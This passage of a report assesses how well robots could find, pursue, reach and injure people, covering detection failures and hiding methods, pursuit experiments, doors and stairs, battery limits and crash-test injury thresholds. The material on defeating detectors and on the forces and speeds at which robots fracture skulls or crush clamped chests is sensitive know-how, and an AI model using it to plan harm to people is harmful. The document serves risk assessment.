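The test is good evidence that a detector can fail completely against people who behave in new ways, but we can learn little from it about robots today. Futurism notes that it is unclear when the test took place, and Scharre says in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* that the results don't indicate what the technology could do in 2023.

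The test was also informal and very small. Two pairs of Marines moved together, so there were at most six separate attempts. A system that caught 39% of such attempts would still miss six in a row about one time in 20:

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05.

The Marines also had the advantage of knowing exactly which behaviour the system had learned to detect, because they had spent six days providing the training examples. Most people hiding from an unfamiliar robot would have to guess what it was trained to detect.

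### What newer AI models get wrong in pictures

Current AI models learn from far more varied images than one squad could provide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which came with a picture. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

That figure is the share of mistakes that were visual, not the share of pictures that the models misread. The models gave 34,128 answers to picture questions, and 5,552 were wrong. About 4,050 of those were visual errors, which makes the visual error rate about 12%. The rate would be lower for ordinary scenes, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people scored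 90.8% on the quarter of the questions that the researchers gave them.

The kinds of mistake matter more here than the total. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). A robot that counted three people as two would still have detected people. In 16% of wrong answers, the error involved something partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring, which is the closest the exam comes to testing whether a model can spot a person crouching behind a sofa.

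Extra reasoning helped very little with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistent answers fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only three on vision. The exam groups its questions into sets of four close variants, and a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. A second look from another angle, which a moving robot gets all the time, might therefore help more than extra reasoning.

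Other results are mixed. In *FlowBench* (2026), an earlier version of Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about how objects were arranged, such as which object was closer to another, while people correctly answered 87.2%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 questions that people find easy and found consistent weaknesses in the models' perception.

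None of these tests put a model in a robot, where it also has to be fast. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game*, found that one large image model took 137 milliseconds to process a frame on a small robot's computer. A robot running at 7 metres per second would cover almost a metre in that time. The small detector they used took about 5 milliseconds, but small detectors generally recognise less. A robot could use a fast detector to chase people and a slower model to search for them, since someone hiding in a cupboard stays in one place.

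### Football and table tennis

Robot sport tests how well robots can see at speed. In 2026, the German team B-Human played what it calls the world's first humanoid football match with 11 robots a side. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that each robot runs a detector 60 times a second to find the ball and the other robots, and recognises teams by the colour of their jerseys. Each robot works out its own position from the lines on the pitch, usually to within about 10 centimetres, although the team checked this only informally.

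B-Human won all the football competitions it entered that year, so its robots' vision is good enough for football, but it is less suited to finding people. Teammates radio their positions to each other, but each robot tracks only the opponents it has seen recently. It would lose track of an opponent that stayed out of view for long enough, though this rarely happens in football because players want to be near the ball.

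Other humanoid football systems have practised finding a lost ball. In *DAVIS* (2026), a robot that uses only a depth camera turns its head to keep the ball near the centre of its view. The software in *SkillX* (2026) trained with delayed and inaccurate information about the ball, which stopped updating whenever the ball left the simulated camera's view. Both skills would be useful for pursuing a person, but neither system had to find something that was deliberately hiding.

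Table tennis gives a better measure of how much a robot loses when it relies on its own cameras. In *SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid played 20 balls using external motion-capture cameras and 20 using cameras on its own body. It hit all 20 and returned 18 to the other side with the external cameras, but hit 19 and returned 12 with its own. The samples are small, but they suggest that onboard vision was good enough for hitting the ball and less good for returning it accurately. Some boxing robots still depend on external tracking.

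The researchers made the onboard test easier by putting seven printed markers on the table to help the robot work out its own position, and by using yellow balls that the software had been set up to recognise. When they switched off the trained ball detector and relied on colour alone, the robot still detected 19 of 20 balls, but it detected none when a large yellow object was nearby.

A ball is also much easier to predict than a person. Once someone has hit it, gravity, air resistance and the bounce determine most of its path, and the robot's estimate gets better as the ball approaches. A person can wait until the robot has committed to a movement and then step aside.

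### Chasing someone who moves out of sight

*Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first experiments in which a four-legged robot chased a person outdoors using only its own sensors, including a single depth camera. The researchers first trained a simulated pursuer that was given its target's true position and future path. They then trained a second pursuer to imitate the first using only what a camera could provide, so it had to infer the target's future path from past movement.

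The real robot turned to look for a person who was out of view, then ran towards where the person was going to be. In simulation, training with the target's future path had cut the time to capture by about three quarters. But one person escaped the real robot by staying outside its field of view. The robot's software also did not account for obstacles, and the researchers reported no success rate for the real chases. The experiment shows that a robot can search for a person, predict their path and intercept them in the open. It provides little evidence about a house, where furniture and walls can hide the person or block the robot.

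More recent work deals with obstacles, but usually the person is willing to be followed. Gupta, Gideon and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation*, built a wheeled robot that follows one selected person through corridors. It uses a camera to distinguish that person from others and a laser scanner to measure the person's position. It needs both because purely visual trackers often lose people in crowds and a laser scan doesn't show which person is which.

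When the person disappears, the robot first assumes that they are still moving at their last speed and in their last direction:

predicted position = last position + last velocity × time out of sight.

This works for a second or so but fails badly when people turn. If someone walking at 1.4 metres per second turns a right-angled corner just as they vanish, then after three seconds the prediction is wrong by

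1.4 × 3 × √2 ≈ 5.9 metres.

Gupta and colleagues gave the robot a map of the corridors and the side on which people normally walk, so it could work out which turnings the person might have taken. In crowded trials, something blocked the robot's view seven times, for one to seven seconds each time. It found the person again five of those seven times, taking up to ten seconds. It also switched identity labels five times and twice failed completely to pick the person out again.

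There were only seven attempts, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The robot's top speed was 0.4 metres per second, less than a third of walking pace, so anyone who wanted to lose it could have walked away. Someone avoiding a robot would also have no reason to keep to the usual side of the corridor.

Researchers are working on both tracking and identifying people. *VP-EVT* (2026) describes software that predicts when other pedestrians will block the robot's view and moves the robot to keep its view clear. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot stayed with the right person while three pedestrians blocked its view, but that person was carrying a sensor. Someone who hijacked a robot might be able to use a victim's phone in a similar way.

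Several robots can also chase a person together, and they don't have to be faster than that person. *AMBUSH* (2026) tested a strategy in which three robots tried to trap a faster robot among obstacles, with one of the pursuers lying in wait. People steered the escaping robot in some trials. However, the arena measured only 5 metres by 5 metres, and a central computer linked the robots.

Li and Zhao's pursuing robots also chased another robot in a small arena, relying only on cameras. They did worse than pursuers that knew every robot's exact position, and the researchers concluded that perception was the main source of error. The task was fairly easy for the cameras, because the escaping robot was bright red and started each round in view.

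### Which ways of hiding probably still work

Most good current systems would probably detect people moving strangely in plain view, as the somersaulting Marines did, because their training images include people sitting, crawling, falling and doing gymnastics. This is an inference from how the models perform on pictures, since none of the 2026 tests repeated what the Marines did.

Darkness alone no longer hides people from robots that have thermal cameras or laser scanners. It still helps people hide from a robot that has only an ordinary camera, unless the robot carries a lamp.

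Camouflage can be less effective against cameras that record light people can't see, such as near-infrared. *Seeing the Unseen* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) analysed pictures of camouflaged objects taken at several wavelengths. The typical contrast between an object and its background was about twice as high in near-infrared light as in visible light, and the paper's detection method found the objects more accurately with the extra wavelengths. However, the objects weren't trying to avoid a robot, and few household robots carry the kind of camera used. Specially patterned clothes can also evade detectors that combine visible and thermal images, as *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) showed.

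The cardboard box is harder to judge, because a current model given a few seconds of video might well flag a box crossing a road, but a small detector that checks each frame for human shapes might not. A person would be much better hidden in a box that stayed still in a garage full of boxes.

Solid cover remains the best way to hide. Cameras, lasers and thermal sensors can't detect someone behind a brick wall, so the robot has to go and look. None of these experiments involved a robot searching an unfamiliar building for a person who stayed quiet and out of sight. A hijacked household robot would have an advantage, because it may already have a floor plan of the home and pictures of the people who live there. But it would still have to check behind every door, and the person could slip back into a room it had already searched.

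## Can robots reach people and keep going?

A robot searching a building for someone has to open doors, climb stairs and still have charge left when it finds them. Speed won't get it past a closed door if it can't turn the handle, and even if it can open every door, it may run out of power before the last room.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015

The best historical baseline is the DARPA Robotics Challenge, whose finals took place in Pomona, California, in June 2015. DARPA launched the contest after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster to speed up work on robots that could go where it was unsafe for people. Twenty-three teams competed in the finals (Pellerin, 2015, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*). Using only the power it carried, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks: driving a car, getting out of it, going through a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in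 a wall, doing a surprise task, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. Each team had two attempts, and the better one counted.

Only three teams completed all eight tasks in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, as Crowe reported in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (2015). The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes 28 seconds. Spice gives the runner-up's time as 50 minutes 26 seconds in *Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015). Ten teams scored more than half the available points, according to Robohub. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), one team's account of its robot, reports that DARPA reduced the number and difficulty of the tasks shortly before the finals.

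These results came from robots and people working together. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own explanations of what went right and wrong. No robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. Operators usually pointed out an object, such as the valve, in the robot's camera images, while the robot planned its own steps and kept its balance.

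Operators also caused many of the failures. Each of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Self-reports can be unreliable, but the teams had little reason to invent mistakes by their own staff.

### Door handles and thresholds

To get through a closed door, a robot must find the handle, turn it, move the door without pushing itself over, and fit its body through the frame. Knight (2015) wrote in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that some of the most advanced robots in the world were "foiled by nothing more complex than a doorknob" that year. Atkeson and colleagues' humanoid caught its head cage on a door frame in rehearsal. Its software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground, which prevented a fall.

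Doorways can stop flying robots too. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes one team's runs in a later DARPA contest, held in tunnels, caves and other underground spaces. The team's drones repeatedly failed to get through doors. A drone that can fly over a garden wall may therefore still be unable to follow someone into a house.

DoorMan, the control program that got a humanoid through 83% of unfamiliar doors in 2025, was a large improvement on 2015. But a person may be behind more than one door. If success at each is independent, the chance of getting through three in a row is

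0.83³ ≈ 0.57.

If the robot can try each door twice, the chance rises to about 92%, assuming a failed attempt doesn't end in a fall and a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. However, trying again takes time, which the person can use to leave.

Thresholds are a problem mainly for small wheels. Suppose a robot pushes an unpowered wheel of radius r horizontally against a step of height h. To lift the wheel over the edge, it must push with a force of

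F = W × √(2rh − h²) ÷ (r − h),

where W is the weight resting on the wheel. At a 2-centimetre threshold, a wheel with a 20-centimetre radius needs a push of about half that weight. A wheel with a 3.5-centimetre radius needs about twice the weight, which is usually more than the robot's other tyres can deliver before they slip. Powered wheels do better because they can pull themselves up by the edge, and a legged robot can step over the threshold if it sees it.

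### Stairs

Several of the wheeled and four-legged robots at the 2015 finals skipped the stairs. This surprised Atkeson and colleagues, because engineers had promoted those designs as better than two legs on difficult ground. According to IEEE Spectrum, the winning robot knelt and rolled on wheels where the floor was flat, and stood up to walk or to reach higher objects.

On stairs, a foot that lands slightly out of place may have nothing under it. On the rough-ground section of the course, one Japanese team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres. If a robot's estimate of its own position drifts by 1% of the distance it walks, it will be off by that much after 4 metres, unless the robot corrects it by looking again. A robot therefore needs to track its position accurately to place its feet as well as to find its way.

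None of the robots used the stair railing. Holding it makes climbing mechanically easier, but each new point of contact changes the calculation that keeps the robot balanced, and the control software of the time handled such changes badly. The team that came second had practised on a replica of the course, but an undetected software bug still helped cause a fall on the stairs.

Tracked robots avoid much of the balance problem. In the underground contest, one drove itself down a flight of stairs after an operator approved the descent, then explored about 150 metres of the lower level. People on that level could not have relied on the stairs to keep that robot away.

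### Loose ground and clutter

A walking robot has to find good footholds, and on gravel, sand or rubble it also has to make them. Atkeson and colleagues explain that the foot must first compact the loose material so that it stays firm under the robot's weight. A camera can show the shape of a pile of rubble but not how far the pile will sink.

At the 2015 finals, robots with wheels or tracks could push through the debris. The two-legged robots that got that far chose to cross tilted concrete blocks instead, because shuffling through debris jammed their feet and picking it up took too long.

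Researchers later tested NASA's Valkyrie humanoid for bomb disposal, in the best documented trial of a humanoid for a job that armies do. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports that 19 of 33 timed runs succeeded. Ten of the 14 failures were falls, and in the other four the robot got into a position it couldn't walk out of. Faulty force readings accounted for six of the failures, and the robot fell four times after stubbing a toe on concrete blocks. It was also slow, and even in the best cases it stood still half the time while its operator decided what to do.

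Robots now try to cross this kind of ground without an operator. CRI's *Finale des Wettbewerbs für humanoide Roboter in Beijing abgehalten* (2026) describes a Chinese university contest in August 2026 in which full-size humanoids competed without remote control for the first time. They had 50 minutes to climb slopes, cross rough ground and do other work, using only their onboard sensors. One student competitor said the industrial setting was very different from his team's laboratory and that their robot needed to cope better with the unexpected.

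Four-legged robots have an advantage here because they can keep more feet on the ground. In *2026机器人勇士挑战赛在北京亦庄举办 全国29支赛队现场“闯关”*, 池 (2026) reports that a four-legged robot shifted its weight to walk steadily across a broken bridge at an obstacle contest for 29 teams in October 2026. These contests are good evidence that robots can cross such obstacles, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed on ground their teams hadn't prepared for.

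### Getting up after a fall

DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) describes many robots falling on the first day of the 2015 finals. Most of the humanoids fell at some point, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. The only robot to get up unaided was CHIMP, a 201-kilogram machine from Carnegie Mellon University with tank-like tracks on all four limbs. It fell while opening the door but still completed all eight tasks that day.

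The ability to get up makes a surprisingly large difference. Suppose a robot meets ten obstacles and has a 10% chance of falling at each. If any fall ends its run, its chance of getting past all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If it gets up after nine falls out of ten, each obstacle has only a 1% chance of stopping it, and its overall chance becomes

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A robot that can get up after a fall still falls just as often, so it is no safer to stand beside. But someone being chased by it can no longer assume that a fall will end the chase.

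Many newer humanoids can get up from a flat floor, but a fall on the stairs or in a doorway is harder to recover from. Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid that several teams used in 2015, couldn't get up reliably even in easier places because it was too top-heavy and its arms were too weak. A fall can also damage the robot. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, some robots fell apart on the track, according to TVB News' *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games wraps up in Beijing* (2026).

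### When the operator can't see

DARPA gave operators at its 2015 robotics finals a poor connection to imitate a disaster and encourage autonomy. IWL, the company that supplied the equipment, describes the setup in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*. A slow link for commands stayed open throughout at 9,600 bits per second, and a fast link sent pictures and three-dimensional scans to the operator at up to 300 million bits per second.

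Once a robot went indoors, the fast link worked only in one-second bursts, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds in between. During the longest blackouts, the operator received new pictures for one second in every 31, or about 3% of the time. The slow link was no substitute. Sending a one-megabyte picture over it would have taken

8,000,000 bits ÷ 9,600 bits per second ≈ 833 seconds,

or nearly 14 minutes. The blackouts became shorter during each run and stopped after 45 minutes.

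IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to send less data, and suggested that they were more autonomous. That is plausible, but a skilled team might also have been better at everything, including compressing its data.

Unplanned failures showed more about what happens when a robot isn't ready to lose its link. Atkeson and colleagues' robot lost contact in front of the stairs for at least six minutes and stood still. CHIMP crashed the car, apparently after losing contact while driving, though Atkeson and colleagues think the robot could easily have stopped by itself. Cutting a robot's link therefore makes people safer only if the robot then does something safe.

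Robots have since become less dependent on constant instructions. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compares teams of robots with and without human supervision in 16 search-and-rescue missions. One operator, who watched the robots but wasn't allowed to step in, said they would have added only "some very high-level guiding". But an operator complained that the system's reliability was "still not there" and that getting the robots running was stressful.

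### What the races add

Robots have improved fastest at running. The table compares the winning times at the two Beijing half-marathons and the two World Humanoid Robot Games.

| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 3.2 |
| 400 metres, large robots | 88.03 s | 38.15 s | 2.3 |
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 |

The 400-metre times come from *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026), which also reports that the Games grew from 280 teams and more than 500 robots to 666 teams and 2,056 robots.

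In 2025, when only six robots finished the half-marathon, many entrants fell, lost their heads or spun out of control, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). By 2026, finishing was no longer limited to large companies. A student team's robot completed the race that year, according to Beihang University's *Beihang robot successfully completes 2026 Humanoid Robot Half Marathon* (2026).

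The share of half-marathon robots under remote control also fell, to about 60%. The next two autonomous robots after the winner finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (2026), so the winner's speed was not a one-time result. However, all three robots came from Honor. All About Industries reported that a remote-controlled robot won the 1,500 metres at the 2025 Games in 6 minutes 34 seconds, and that the runner-up ran autonomously.

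The 2026 half-marathon, run on city streets, had some of the obstacles a pursuer would meet, but no doors or stairs. The course included slopes, sharp bends, manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces, and autonomous teams could help their robots in only four kinds of situation (李, 2026). But barriers or strips of greenery kept the human runners out of the robots' way, and *Race to Start This Weekend!* (Beijing government, 2026) describes a full rehearsal that the organisers held on the course a week before the race.

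Stopping the robots was also a problem. At the 2026 Games, operators started them by remote control at the starting gun, and officials prompted the operators over an intercom to stop them remotely after the finish line, according to *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Organisers put crash mats at the end of the 100-metre track. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) describes a robot that lost its balance and crashed just after finishing in 9.39 seconds.

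The physics explains the mats. A robot that covers 100 metres in 8.64 seconds averages 11.6 metres per second. If its feet grip the ground with a friction coefficient of 0.7, its shortest stopping distance is

v² ÷ (2μg) = 11.6² ÷ (2 × 0.7 × 9.8) ≈ 9.8 metres.

Most rooms are too short for a robot to move at its racing speed, so in a house it would have to move at a small fraction of that speed to avoid hitting the walls. Sprint records therefore matter much more for people in open spaces, such as car parks, than for people in houses.

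### How long a battery lasts

A robot's running time is its battery's energy divided by the average power it uses:

running time = battery energy ÷ average power.

When Tesla showed a prototype of its Optimus humanoid in 2022, it gave a battery capacity of 2.3 kilowatt-hours, or 2,300 watt-hours. The robot used about 500 watts for a brisk walk and 100 watts while sitting. It could therefore walk for

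2,300 ÷ 500 = 4.6 hours

or sit for 23 hours. If running and forcing its way past obstacles raised the average to 1,500 watts, a figure chosen only for illustration, the battery would last about an hour and a half.

Waiting uses energy too. If the robot sat for ten hours before it moved, it would use 1,000 watt-hours and have enough left for 2.6 hours of walking. A robot that could switch itself almost completely off would use much less, but it couldn't watch for anyone in that state.

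Climbing stairs costs less energy than one might expect. Lifting the 73-kilogram prototype by 3 metres, about one storey, takes

73 × 9.8 × 3 ≈ 2,100 joules,

which is 0.6 watt-hours. Even if inefficient motors used five times as much, the climb would take only about 0.1% of the battery. What makes stairs difficult for a humanoid is balance.

A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second for 4.6 hours covers about 25 kilometres. A limited battery therefore gives little protection against a charged robot already in the building, but much more against one that has to come from far away or search many buildings.

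Heat can stop a robot well before its battery runs out. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the current squared, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. At a robotics competition in 2015, Atlas robots' forearm motors overheated and shut down. The winning team had paid close attention to cooling.

Heat still affects how robots move. One 400-metre champion at the 2026 Games ran with its hands near its face. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), an engineer explains that swinging the arms fast would have heated the shoulder joints and used too much energy for the robot to last the full distance. In longer races, the hip joints are the main concern. The Unitree G1 needs to cool for ten minutes after five to 15 minutes of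 work, so it is active for between a third and 60% of the time, however much charge it has.

### Charging and repairs

A 1.5-kilowatt charger would take about an hour and a half to fill the Optimus prototype's battery, or slightly longer with losses. A person can swap in a spare battery in minutes. The half-marathon rules allowed battery swaps, and judges recorded them. Caixin Global (2026) says the 2026 winner had two batteries designed to be replaced quickly while the robot stays on. Its 50-minute run is therefore uncertain evidence of how long it could run at that speed without help.

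Broken parts limit a robot over a longer period. Atkeson and colleagues report that their Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and that both of its electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. If failures strike at random and come every T hours on average, the chance that a robot gets through t hours without one is

e^(−t/T).

A robot that fails on average once every ten hours has a 90% chance of running for an hour without failing, but only a 9% chance of lasting a full day. Commercial robots should be more reliable than a research machine from 2015, but the calculation shows why a robot could be reliable enough for a short attack and still far too unreliable for the campaigns and insurgencies that Vermeer and colleagues fear.

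Human helpers can remove most of these limits for one robot by changing its battery, replacing a joint, standing it up after a fall and carrying it past a staircase. Helping thousands of robots would be much harder. If 7,000 humanoids ran continuously and each failed every ten hours, they would need about 700 repairs an hour. The mechanics would also need spare parts, and workshops that other people could find and close.

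### Ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tests ground robots harder than any contest does, because an enemy is trying to destroy them. Most are wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry supplies to the front or bring back the wounded, and some carry weapons. People steer nearly all of them by remote control. The Decoder reported that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. This is strong evidence that such machines can reach a defended place and be useful there, but little evidence that they could do so without human control. We also can't tell from one success how many other robots never arrived.

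Ground robots are vulnerable partly because they are slow. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second takes about 83 minutes to cover 10 kilometres, while a drone flying at 20 metres per second takes about eight. Defenders have ten times as long to notice the vehicle and send a drone after it. Mines and mud can also stop the vehicle, and if it tips into a ditch, it stays there until someone risks their life to retrieve it.

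Its radio link is also weaker than a drone's. Over flat, open ground, the distance in kilometres at which two antennas can still see each other is about

3.6 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. Two antennas 1 metre above the ground lose sight of each other at about 7 kilometres, and hills, trees and buildings shorten that a great deal. If one of them is on a drone 100 metres up, the distance grows to about 40 kilometres. Operators can therefore use drones as relays, or satellite links, but each relay is one more thing that can fail or come under attack.

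A robot can also carry relays and drop them as it goes, but this can easily go wrong. In the underground contest, the tracked robot that went down the stairs later turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all its relays, because its team had left them out of the software's model of the robot's body. The robot was still within range, so losing them did no harm that time.

Soldiers charge, repair and load these vehicles before each trip. A hijacked household robot might not get similar help once its owner became suspicious, but it would not have to cross a minefield and might only need to travel from its charger to the next room.

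## Can robots injure or overpower a person who resists?

Even if a robot gets through every door and has enough charge left, the person it is trying to hurt may pull away, push back or try to knock it over. Engineers have measured fairly well how hard a robot must hit to injure a person who doesn't react. There is much less evidence about people who resist, and most of it comes from robots boxing each other and from one fight staged for an audience.

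### Brief impacts and clamping

How badly a robot injures someone depends heavily on whether their body can move away. If there is free space behind them, the impact is brief, because the robot knocks them backwards and loses contact within a fraction of a second. If a wall, the floor or another part of the robot holds them in place, the robot clamps them and can keep pressing.

Clamping causes much of the harm robots do in factories, including many of the deaths that Layne counted. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) cites a United Auto Workers report indicating that most robot injuries involve clamping.

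### The German crash tests

Sami Haddadin of DLR, the German Aerospace Center, led the best-known crash tests of robots, using the car industry's methods. At the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre, a 14-kilogram robot arm designed to work beside people struck a standard crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. Every measure of injury to the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band on the European car-safety scale. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) say the results surprised them and other robot specialists, but not the club's staff.

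The arm then struck a human volunteer on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second, and on the head at up to 1.5 metres per second, without causing injury.

The team also tested three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, against a simplified dummy head. At the same speed, the two heaviest robots produced almost the same head-injury scores, although one weighed ten times as much as the other. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot's score corresponded to only a 3.6% chance of a serious head injury.

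A simple model explains why weight mattered so little. If the part of the body that the robot hits behaves like a spring, the greatest force during a brief impact is

F = v × √(μk).

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the person come together, in metres per second. The stiffness k is the force per metre of compression of that part of the body, in newtons per metre. The reduced mass μ, in kilograms, combines the two colliding masses:

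μ = Mm ÷ (M + m),

where M is the robot's effective mass, meaning the share of its mass that takes part in the collision, and m is the effective mass of the part of the body it hits.

The reduced mass of the robot and the head, μ, can never exceed the head's mass, m, however heavy the robot is. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that, because a head weighs only a few kilograms, a robot with an effective mass of 17 kilograms produces 90% of the greatest possible force at a given speed. Making the robot heavier than that adds little force, while doubling its speed doubles the force. They compare a collision with an enormous robot at 2 metres per second to running into a wall at that speed.

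Clamping is different because the person can't move back, so their body has to take the robot's whole momentum. The table gives Haddadin and colleagues' simulated results for robots that hit a clamped chest at 2 metres per second.

| Robot's weight | Force on the chest | Compression of the chest | Injury predicted from compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 kg | 740 N | 1.4 cm | None |
| 54 kg | 850 N | 3.1 cm | None |
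| 235 kg | 2,840 N | 6.6 cm | Moderate |
| 2,350 kg | 14,280 N | 22.8 cm | Fatal |

Each simulated robot braked as hard as it could once it touched the chest. A robot under an attacker's control might keep pushing, so these figures could be too low for a deliberate attack. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes clamping as a source of injury that researchers must focus on, especially for larger robots.

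These results are consistent with Brooks's view that a robot's weight is one of its main dangers, because a humanoid that falls on someone presses them against the floor, which is clamping. His view would be wrong only for a heavy robot that bumps slowly into someone with room to step back.

Faces are more fragile than chests. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break most of the facial and skull bones that the team studied. The forehead can withstand an impact at about 2 metres per second. If the head is clamped, even the 14-kilogram arm could break the upper jaw at 2 metres per second, but not at 1 metre per second.

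Claims that factory arms and Figure's humanoids could fracture a skull are plausible for a fast blow, or when the head is against a wall. They are much less plausible for a slow blow to the forehead of someone who is free to move.

A light robot can also do serious damage without moving fast. As a robot's elbow straightens, its hand moves more slowly but pushes harder, like a nutcracker. The 14-kilogram arm could in theory break a person's clamped jaw this way. Injury scores based on head acceleration would not capture this danger. However, slow clamping gives the robot's software time to detect the contact and make the arm back off. In a brief impact, the force peaks and fades within about ten milliseconds, before the motors can respond effectively.

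All these tests used fixed arms, most of them at modest speeds. The Technical University of Munich's page *Injury Biomechanics and Safety* describes later work that extends the analysis to humanoids. The tests also assumed that the person didn't see the blow coming. Someone resisting might reduce the force by turning their head or leaning away, or increase it by stepping towards the robot.

### Force limits for robots that work beside people

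Safety standards set limits well below the level at which blunt contact begins to injure people. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, allowed a robot to work with people if it stayed within any one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 metres per second, a power of 80 watts or a force of 150 newtons. Haddadin and colleagues thought these limits were unnecessarily strict for blunt contact and too lax for some tools. They report that a blade pierces bare skin at an average of 76.5 newtons, about half the permitted force.

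In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 introduced separate force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now includes them. The pressure limits come from a study in which 100 volunteers indicated when contact began to hurt, so they mark the start of pain, not injury.

For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for clamping and twice that, 280 newtons, for a brief impact. The specification then turns the force formula round to find the highest permissible speed:

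v = F ÷ √(μk).

The published values for the chest are an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms,

μ = (10 × 40) ÷ (10 + 40) = 8 kilograms

v = 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second.

For a 50-kilogram humanoid that walks into someone like a solid block, μ is about 22 kilograms and the limit falls to 0.38 metres per second. For an infinitely heavy robot, μ is 40 kilograms and the limit is 0.28 metres per second. All three limits are well below normal walking speed.

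A robot that exceeds the limit won't necessarily injure anyone. At 1 metre per second, the 50-kilogram humanoid would hit a chest with about 750 newtons, nearly three times what the specification allows. But DLR's volunteer was unhurt after a chest impact at 2.7 metres per second. If the arm had an effective mass of about 4 kilograms, as it did in the head tests, the formula gives that impact a force of roughly 800 newtons. One volunteer is a very small sample, and an older person's ribs might well break. Still, a robot probably has to exceed these limits by a wide margin before it can reliably disable a healthy adult with a blunt blow.

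The limit for the face is much lower, at 65 newtons, and the specification makes no extra allowance for brief impacts to the head. A robot that complies with the specification therefore has to avoid hitting people in the head.

### Energy limits for drones flown over people

US rules for small drones limit injury by using energy instead of force. Under rules in force since 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration sorts drones that fly over people into four categories:

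- Category 1 drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams).
- Category 2 drones must cause less severe injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of kinetic energy.
- Category 3 drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules), but can't fly over open-air crowds.
- Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate.

Drones in the first three categories also can't have exposed rotors that could cut skin.

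The limit applies to the injury a drone causes, so a drone that bends or breaks on impact may carry more than 15 joules. A rigid half-kilogram drone would reach 15 joules after falling about 3 metres, and at 10 metres per second it would have too much energy for Category 2.

A 50-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has as much energy as that drone, but the drone could do much more harm to a person's head. ISO/TS 15066 gives the skull an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms and a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre. With these values, the force formula gives about 780 newtons for the humanoid and 2,600 for the drone. The drone's force is higher because it gives up nearly all its energy in the collision, while the humanoid keeps most of its own.

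The figure for the drone is an upper estimate, because real drones are less rigid than assumed. But Haddadin and colleagues cite evidence that a forehead can fracture at 2,000 to 3,000 newtons if the contact area is small. A fast, unarmed drone could therefore seriously injure someone, although it would usually break on the first impact.

### Humanoids that box by themselves

Crash tests show what happens when a robot hits someone, but not whether it can hit an opponent who moves. Autonomous boxing is the closest test of that.

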